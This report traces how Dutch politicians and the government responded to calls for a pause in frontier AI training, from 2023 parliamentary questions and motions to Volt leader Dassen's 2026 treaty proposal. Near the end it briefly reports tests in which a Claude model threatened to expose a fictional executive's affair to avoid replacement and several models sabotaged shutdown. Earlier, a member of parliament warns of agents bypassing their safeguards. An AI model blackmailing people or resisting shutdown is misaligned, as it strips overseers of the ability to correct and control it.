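Calls for limits became much more prominent in September 2026. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that American lawmakers, including Senator Bernie Sanders, had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department for AI. The bill goes further than a temporary pause, but it would not bind other countries. Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning in his TIME article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

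The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies also made new commitments that month related to a proposed slowdown, according to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). PauseAI had been asking company leaders for public support since 2023, though a slowdown is weaker than a pause. AI also topped the agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, but expectations seem to have been low, judging by the title of the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). At the United Nations, world leaders called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for practical solutions.

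On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene;
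- developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks;
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help in testing their models, but announced no penalty for those that decline. The independent checks resemble part of PauseAI's proposal, but PauseAI wanted an agency with the power to refuse approval for training. The announcement contains no pause, no limit on computing power and no requirement for approval before training.

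## How did Dutch politicians respond to the call for a pause?

Dutch politicians dealt with the idea of a pause several times, but none is known to have responded to the protesters in The Hague. In June 2023, about six weeks before the first Hague protest, the government answered a question about the open letter calling for a pause but did not support one. In May 2024, the House of Representatives voted almost unanimously for a diplomatic strategy against disruptive AI, which covered some of the same concerns as PauseAI's but did not include a pause.

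### No known contact with the protesters

Searches found no politician who attended a PauseAI protest in The Hague, spoke at one or met the organisers. A search of parliamentary documents for the movement's name also found nothing. This doesn't rule out private contact, because members of the House don't have to publish whom they meet.

The politicians' silence on the Hague protests is not very surprising. Members of parliament often submit written questions after reading something in the news, and no newspaper is known to have reported on the protests. The open letter of March 2023, by contrast, made headlines around the world, and a Dutch member of parliament asked about it within days.

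### Leijten's question and the government's answer

Renske Leijten, a member for the Socialist Party (SP), submitted five questions to State Secretary Van Huffelen on 30 March 2023, two months before PauseAI's first protest in Brussels. The House published the exchange as *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2023). In her fourth question, Leijten asked whether Van Huffelen agreed with the call for a pause, but she described it as a pause in the *use* of far-reaching AI, whereas the letter had called only for a pause in training.

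Van Huffelen replied on 27 June, almost three months later, without saying directly whether she supported a pause. She recognised the concerns in the letter and thought it was good that the signatories had raised them. But she wrote that the letter was largely about future developments, while generative AI was already affecting education and spreading disinformation. She argued that a pause would not solve those problems, so the government also had to act now.

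Van Huffelen was right that a pause would leave existing harms in place. Students could still have cheated with GPT-4 if nobody had trained GPT-5. But the signatories wanted a pause to address a different problem, and a government can restrict the training of new models while it regulates those already in use. Her argument would count against a pause only if campaigning for one took effort away from reducing present harms. Some of PauseAI's critics believed it did, but Van Huffelen did not argue this.

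Van Huffelen's answer to Leijten's first question comes closer to the real disagreement. She cited the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an official advisory body, which had concluded that nobody can predict how new AI will affect public values. The government should therefore keep listening to society and learn as it went along. Barten and Meindertsma considered this kind of trial and error too risky with a superintelligence. It is a reasonable way to deal with exam fraud, but Van Huffelen did not discuss whether an AI could escape human control.

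She relied mainly on the European Union's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. She described it as product law, under which companies may sell an AI system in Europe only if it meets certain requirements, which are stricter for systems that could endanger health, safety or human rights. This approach works for a faulty medical program but offers less protection against a model that is dangerous before anyone sells it, for example because someone steals it from the laboratory.

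Van Huffelen also called the letter a boost for the Dutch and European approach, treating a demand for a pause as support for rules the government already wanted. She could instead have pointed out that the Netherlands had no frontier laboratory to pause. That would have made the pause a matter for diplomacy, which is how Dutch politicians later treated the wider problem of dangerous AI.

### The motions of 2023

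The House debated AI on 28 March, two days before Leijten submitted her questions. Nobody mentioned the open letter in that debate, which is published in the Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie*. Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD, Rutte's liberal party, cited chatbots that had told users they wanted to be human, and a newspaper report about a Belgian who had killed himself after talking to one. Van Weerdenburg of the Party for Freedom (PVV) replied that chatbots produced such statements in response to what users typed, and that the House should not pretend AI could already think for itself.

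Three motions from that debate went to a vote on 4 April, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023):

- Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga wanted a coordination centre for AI, as the WRR had advised. Economic affairs minister Adriaansens advised against it because she thought existing cooperation was enough, and the House rejected it.
- Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023), in *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, asked the government to list AI's possible harms and talk to organisations about reducing the risks before the AI Act took effect. The House adopted it, with only Van Haga's group against.
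- Dekker-Abdulaziz, a member for Van Huffelen's party D66, and Rajkowski asked for a general policy on new AI products, covering their potential and their risks. The House adopted this by the same margin.

Dekker-Abdulaziz also tabled a motion on 28 March that was closer to PauseAI's subject. In *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023), she asked the government to consider how it could encourage research on AI safety, for example through NWO, the Dutch research council. She based this on "alignment", which she defined as developing AI in accordance with society's norms and values. That definition covers discriminatory algorithms as well as superintelligence. No record of a vote has been found. Even if the House adopted the motion, the government could have funded the research without asking any company to slow down.

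The first known AI motion after the Wijnhaven protest came about six weeks later, during the general debate on the government's plans for the coming year. Laurens Dassen, the leader of the pro-European party Volt, asked every ministry to analyse how AI would affect jobs, policymaking and the government's own work, but he did not ask for limits on AI development. The IT news site Computable reported that Rutte expected a lot of bureaucracy and asked Dassen to delay the motion until Van Huffelen had finished her policy paper on generative AI. Dassen put it to a vote anyway, and a large majority supported it.

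### The paper on generative AI

Van Huffelen sent the House her paper on 18 January 2024. In an annex, *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen die betrekking hebben op de overheidsbrede visie*, the government listed the motions it considered at least partly dealt with. They included Dassen's motion, the two the House had adopted in April 2023, and one asking the government to examine whether the country needed an advisory body on AI.

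Members for GroenLinks-PvdA, the joint green and Labour group, thought the paper was too vague about artificial general intelligence. They asked what the Netherlands was doing about it and whether the government would develop a strategy. Van Huffelen replied in June 2024 that scientists agreed nobody had built such a system but disagreed about whether and when anyone would. The government would follow developments closely, according to the Tweede Kamer's record of the exchange. If a model showed signs of general intelligence, its risks would count as "systemic risks" under the AI Act, and the company offering it would have to identify and reduce them.

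The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the same limit as in PauseAI's proposal. A company whose model exceeds it must test the model, including by trying to get around its safeguards, and deal with the risks it finds, whereas PauseAI wanted a guarantee of safety before training began.

The GroenLinks-PvdA members also called for some restraint, asking for far-reaching regulation of the market before the country made full use of AI's opportunities. This is perhaps the closest any party came to supporting a pause in these exchanges, but the members wanted caution in adopting AI and did not propose a limit on training. They ended by asking about the government's own trials of generative AI, and Van Huffelen answered only that question.

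### The motion on losing control of AI

Jesse Six Dijkstra entered the House after the November 2023 election as a member for the new party NSC. On 22 April 2024 he opened a committee debate with Van Huffelen, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2024). He suggested a language model to help members and the public search parliamentary documents, but he worried about the next generations of AI, especially autonomous agents that could bypass their own safeguards. He said disruption could come from a lack of control as well as from people with bad intentions, and asked what anyone could do once the big red off switch stopped working.

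Six Dijkstra's first example was cybersecurity. He told the committee that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of digital vulnerabilities when given a written description, compared with 0% for earlier models. That figure came from a test of only 15 known flaws, and GPT-4 exploited 7% of them without the descriptions. The 87% figure was therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could find the unknown flaws Meindertsma feared, though Six Dijkstra was right to expect later models to do better.

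With Don Ceder of the ChristenUnie and Rajkowski, he then tabled a motion. In *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s* (2024), the three members noted that most advanced AI development takes place outside Europe. They warned that it could lead to automated cyber sabotage, mass surveillance and large disinformation campaigns, and that people could lose their grip on advanced autonomous systems. They asked the government to do two things:

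- examine how AI could threaten society and the democratic rule of law, and what the Netherlands could do to become more resilient;
- produce an international AI strategy for the diplomacy needed to counter the development and use of disruptive autonomous systems worldwide.

Van Huffelen left the motion to the House's judgement, which in Dutch politics means the government has no objection. She said the government was already working hard on international rules for AI. On 14 May, Barbara Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA added her name to the final version, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s* (2024), which kept the original wording. The House adopted it that day with only Forum for Democracy against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Digitalisering* (2024). All four parties about to form the next government voted for it.

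The motion has more in common with PauseAI's demands than its cautious wording suggests. It covers the development of AI as well as its use, and it treats loss of control as a separate risk. Its supporters also wanted the Netherlands to seek action abroad.

Six Dijkstra and his colleagues did not define the key term in their motion. A "disruptive autonomous system" could be a superintelligence, a swarm of drones or a program that spreads disinformation. Unlike PauseAI, they proposed no limit on training, no treaty and no agency. They also set no deadline. A government could use the motion to argue for a global pause, but it could also carry out the motion by attending more conferences.

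### What the government did with the motion

In December 2024 the two Dutch intelligence services and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security published an analysis of the threats AI poses to national security. They concluded that AI would probably strengthen nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands. The government later counted the analysis as fulfilling the motion's first request.

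The strategy took much longer. On 17 June 2025 the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV, 2025), which advises the government on foreign policy, urged the government to produce one and repeated the motion's words about countering disruptive autonomous systems. The council acknowledged that some experts considered AI an existential danger, but it was more worried about the power of a few American companies and the effects of AI on democracy. Its six policy aims include enforcing existing laws, making Europe less dependent on foreign companies and promoting international rules. None is a pause or a treaty limiting frontier AI. The council compared AI to aircraft, cars and medicines, which governments regulate without giving up their benefits.

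The cabinet endorsed the council's analysis in December. In its *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025), it also backed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and wanted as many countries as possible to join. The convention is legally binding and requires members to protect those values against present and future risks from AI, but it does not limit how powerful a model may be.

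The same letter shows that the Netherlands could start international talks on AI. It had launched a summit on the responsible military use of AI in 2023 and later initiated the first United Nations resolution on the subject, which passed with a large majority in 2024. Dutch diplomats could have pressed for talks on frontier AI too, though they would have needed to persuade the United States and China to accept limits.

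The strategy appeared on 3 July 2026, more than two years after the vote. In *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts (2026) presented it as carrying out Six Dijkstra's motion. In the strategy, the government set itself three tasks: making the country more competitive, strengthening its control over its own AI while securing access to the most advanced models, and ensuring that people use AI responsibly and safely. The government's English summary, *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026), also emphasises AI's benefits for cyber resilience and defence.

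The House had asked for diplomacy against dangerous systems, and safety became one of three tasks. The second task, access to the newest models, gives the government a reason to oppose a pause, since that access depends on someone continuing to train them. Access had become a pressing concern by then. Dassen wrote in June that an American export ban had cut foreign users off from Mythos, Anthropic's model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Dutch government later acknowledged, in answers to parliamentary questions, that relying on frontier models from outside the EU also made the country more dependent on foreign suppliers.

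### Dassen's proposal for a treaty

Dassen went further than the government. On 25 June 2026 he sent the House a policy paper, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, with proposals for the House to put to the cabinet, and a covering letter, *Geleidende brief* (2026). In the paper, he called for a worldwide coalition to ban AI that poses too great a risk to human dignity, and for a non-proliferation treaty modelled on the one for nuclear weapons. He also wanted scientists and companies such as ASML to discuss building a verification mechanism into AI chips, so that inspectors could check where and how people used them.

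He described the risk of losing control of AI in terms familiar to PauseAI's supporters. In one test he cited, Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to avoid being replaced. In another, eight of thirteen models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. He also mentioned Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building AI data centres, but his own proposals include neither a moratorium nor a pause in training.

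A treaty modelled on the nuclear one would not necessarily amount to a pause either. The nuclear treaty recognises five countries as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. The five promised to work towards disarmament but still have them. A close copy for AI could let American and Chinese companies keep their most powerful models while stopping other countries from catching up. This would fit poorly with Dassen's other aims, including a European AI industry and Dutch investment in a very large European computing centre.

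By Dassen's count, members of the House had recently been tabling around 25 motions on AI a year, just over half a percent of all motions. Of the 69 he classified, 40 mainly promoted AI and 29 expressed concern, but only eight asked for regulation. Dassen wanted to show that the House was neglecting AI, and the total depends on what counts as an AI motion. Still, the small number that asked for regulation helps explain why none of the motions described here called for a pause.

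### Did the protests influence policy?

The order of events rules out the most direct kinds of influence by PauseAI. Leijten asked about the pause before PauseAI existed, and Van Huffelen answered before anyone had protested in The Hague. The House had also requested the generative AI paper in April 2023. Six Dijkstra tabled his motion three weeks before the international protest day of 13 May 2024. The House voted on it the day after the protests, but the government had already indicated that it had no objection, and the motion's wording did not change.

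There is no sign that the August 2023 protest influenced Six Dijkstra, although it came early enough to have done so. He was not yet a member of the House at the time, and he had other sources for his concerns. In the April debate he mentioned research on GPT-4 and the Bletchley summit. He had also attended a conference on AI for European parliamentarians in January 2024, according to a report by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. That conference is a less likely source of his fear of losing control of AI, since its main sessions were about the creative sector, education, health care and public services.

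He did say that many Dutch people were worried about the speed of AI development, and that he understood them. PauseAI may have contributed a little to this worry through interviews with Meindertsma, which reached far more people than a flyer at Wijnhaven could. But the open letter, the statement on extinction and ChatGPT had reached many more, so it is hard to attribute any particular decision to the movement.

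Dassen's interest in ASML is a more notable overlap, because PauseAI had protested about the company in Amsterdam six months before his paper. But any Dutch politician looking for influence over AI would soon think of ASML, and Dassen's request was milder than PauseAI's. He wanted the company to join talks about verification, while PauseAI wanted the government to restrict its sales.

In their July 2026 letter, Berendsen and colleagues wrote that public debate about AI was becoming more intense, and gave an encyclical by the Pope as their example.
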